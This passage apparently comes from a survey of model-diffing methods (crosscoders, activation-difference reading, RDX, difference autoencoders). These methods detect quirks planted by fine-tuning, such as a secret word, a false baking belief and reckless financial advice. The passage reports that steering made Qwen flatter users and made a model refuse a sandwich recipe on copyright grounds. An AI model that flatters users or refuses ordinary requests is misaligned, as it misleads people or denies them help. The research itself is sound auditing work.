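The Delta-Crosscoder paper tests its method on ten models that had each acquired a known quirk through fine-tuning, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give reckless financial advice. For each model, the three non-shared features with the highest relative size were used for steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A method succeeded on a model if steering and the texts that activated the feature most both pointed to the quirk. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a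 crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

Steering also worked on base models. One base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but agreed with the claim when steered. The result was less clear for a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, because steering its base model produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

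The other methods' failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them "false positives". Training Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B was a better test for false positives. All the non-shared features had relative sizes between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't find a difference where none existed. Showing that it finds nothing important between two models that differ only in their training seeds would be harder, and more useful for explaining why a prediction flips.

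### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can compare two models with different numbers of neurons, whose activations can't be subtracted from each other. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the crosscoder's features in advance into those for model A, those for model B, and shared ones. A feature in A's group can't be computed from B's activations or used to reconstruct them. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder for the first pair had 131,072 features, and in the main experiments they reserved 5 percent as exclusive to one model or the other.

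Researchers tested whether the shared features connected the two models by transferring steering vectors from Llama to Qwen. They first found directions in Llama that made it sycophantic, evil or prone to hallucinate, without using the crosscoder. For each direction, they selected the shared features with the most similar Llama decoder vectors and averaged those features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. Adding the translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as Llama did. No single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any of the three directions, so the crosscoder had not learned one feature that matched any of them.

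The exclusive features included one in Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives, one in Llama for American exceptionalism, and one in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with the copyright feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a sandwich recipe.

But this design guarantees that some features will be exclusive, even if the models have no real differences. In simulations with known answers, it found more of the truly exclusive concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features in the real models don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method to find candidates to test. Training with other seeds always recovered the main Chinese Communist Party feature, but sometimes missed the American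 one and some narrower ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that "exclusive" applies to the representation, so Llama may well contain information about a concept without having a single direction for it that corresponds to Qwen's.

### Reading the average difference

After narrow fine-tuning, an analyst may not need to learn any features at all. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary texts through 33 fine-tuned models and the models they came from. At each of the first five token positions, it averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer. It then read the average in three ways:

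- The logit lens applies the model's final layer directly to the difference to see which tokens it promotes.
- Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt designed to make the model name what it represents.
- Steering adds the difference to the activations while the model writes.

The averages often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that received these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying the details.

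The paper's tentative explanation is a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to treat every text as if it were about the same subject. Removing the average activation difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, so the method may find much less after broader training.

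An average difference only partly explains individual flips. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every input's last hidden representation and the head stays the same, every input's logit moves by the same amount. A shift of +0.3 would reverse a refusal with a logit of −0.25 but not one with a logit of −2. The average would explain why logits rose, but explaining why a particular applicant's prediction flipped would also require her original logit.

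### Groups of images that only one network puts together

For image models, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, describe differences with groups of images instead of directions. Their method, RDX, looks for images that are close together in network A but not in network B:

1. For each image, rank all the others by distance in each network.
2. For each pair of images i and j, calculate G = tanh(γ (D_A − D_B) / min(D_A, D_B)), where D_A and D_B are j's ranks in i's two lists. G is negative if the pair is closer in A.
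3. Turn these values into links between images, with the strongest links for the most negative values.
4. Use spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into tightly linked groups, and show 9 to 25 images from each group.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. With γ = 1, ranks of 500 and 600 give −0.20, while ranks of 1 and 101 give almost −1. Because the method uses only distances within each network, it doesn't require paired neurons or any training. An optional step first aligns the two representations to maximise their CKA.

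Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on networks with known differences. For example, they trained two networks on normal and upside-down digits, one with the same labels for both orientations and one with separate labels. RDX showed groups of digits in which only the first network mixed the two orientations. Established methods that separately extract concepts from each network produced groups that were hard to interpret.

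Kondapaneni and colleagues scored each method by how often two images from the same group were closer in A than in B. RDX scored highest in all their comparisons, partly because the score uses the same ranks that RDX uses to form its groups. The score also doesn't measure whether people understand the groups, and they found that two methods with equal scores could highlight quite different things. In a comparison on maple species, only some of the groups matched differences in classification.

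### From a differing feature to one changed prediction

All these methods can produce a long list of differences, most of which may be unrelated to why the networks' predictions differ on a particular input. To find the relevant ones, an analyst can measure each feature on that input, remove it from the new network's activations or add it to the old network's, and check how much the logit gap shrinks.

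Suppose two networks have the same head, with logit = h2 − 0.5. For one applicant, the activations are (1, 0.2) in the old network and (3.6, 1) in the new one, so the logit rises from −0.3 to +0.5. A difference autoencoder splits the change of (2.6, 0.8) into two features, one with direction (1, 0) and strength 2, and the other with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 1. Removing the second feature returns the logit to the old network's value of −0.3, while removing the first leaves it at +0.5, even though the first is stronger.

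Removing a feature at the strength it has on this input tests what it contributed to this prediction. Steering with a much larger multiple of its direction shows only that the direction can produce such an answer. As with other patches, removing a random vector of the same length is a useful control.

Chopra, Lindsey et al., Mishra-Sharma et al., and Kondapaneni et al. only describe the features. Minder et al. use the features' actual strengths but average the results over 512 conversations. Kassem et al., as well as Jiralerspong and Bricken, steer features and test the outputs, which shows what a feature can do but not why a particular answer changed.

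In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) come closest to explaining a single changed prediction. They trained a difference autoencoder with 18,000 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They picked a point in the chat model's reply to an inappropriate request where the models disagreed about the next token. The base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99, while the chat model wrote "you". For each feature, they estimated how much adding it to the base model would reduce the KL divergence between the models' predictions at that point. Steering with the highest-ranked feature made the base model predict "you" and halved the divergence.

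The base model translated the phrase in the request 92 percent of the time when it continued from a quotation mark and 71 percent of the time when it continued from "you", so that one token affected the rest of the reply.

This is a single example, and half the gap remained. The researchers also chose the feature because it had the largest estimated effect on this gap, so some reduction was likely. A test on other tokens where the same feature is active would be more convincing. In a separate experiment, they steered a hybrid of the two models with another feature, and the share of replies that continued a greeting with "or concerns" fell from 42 to 2 percent. That feature seems to suppress the phrase, so a feature can also explain why a network stopped giving its old answer.
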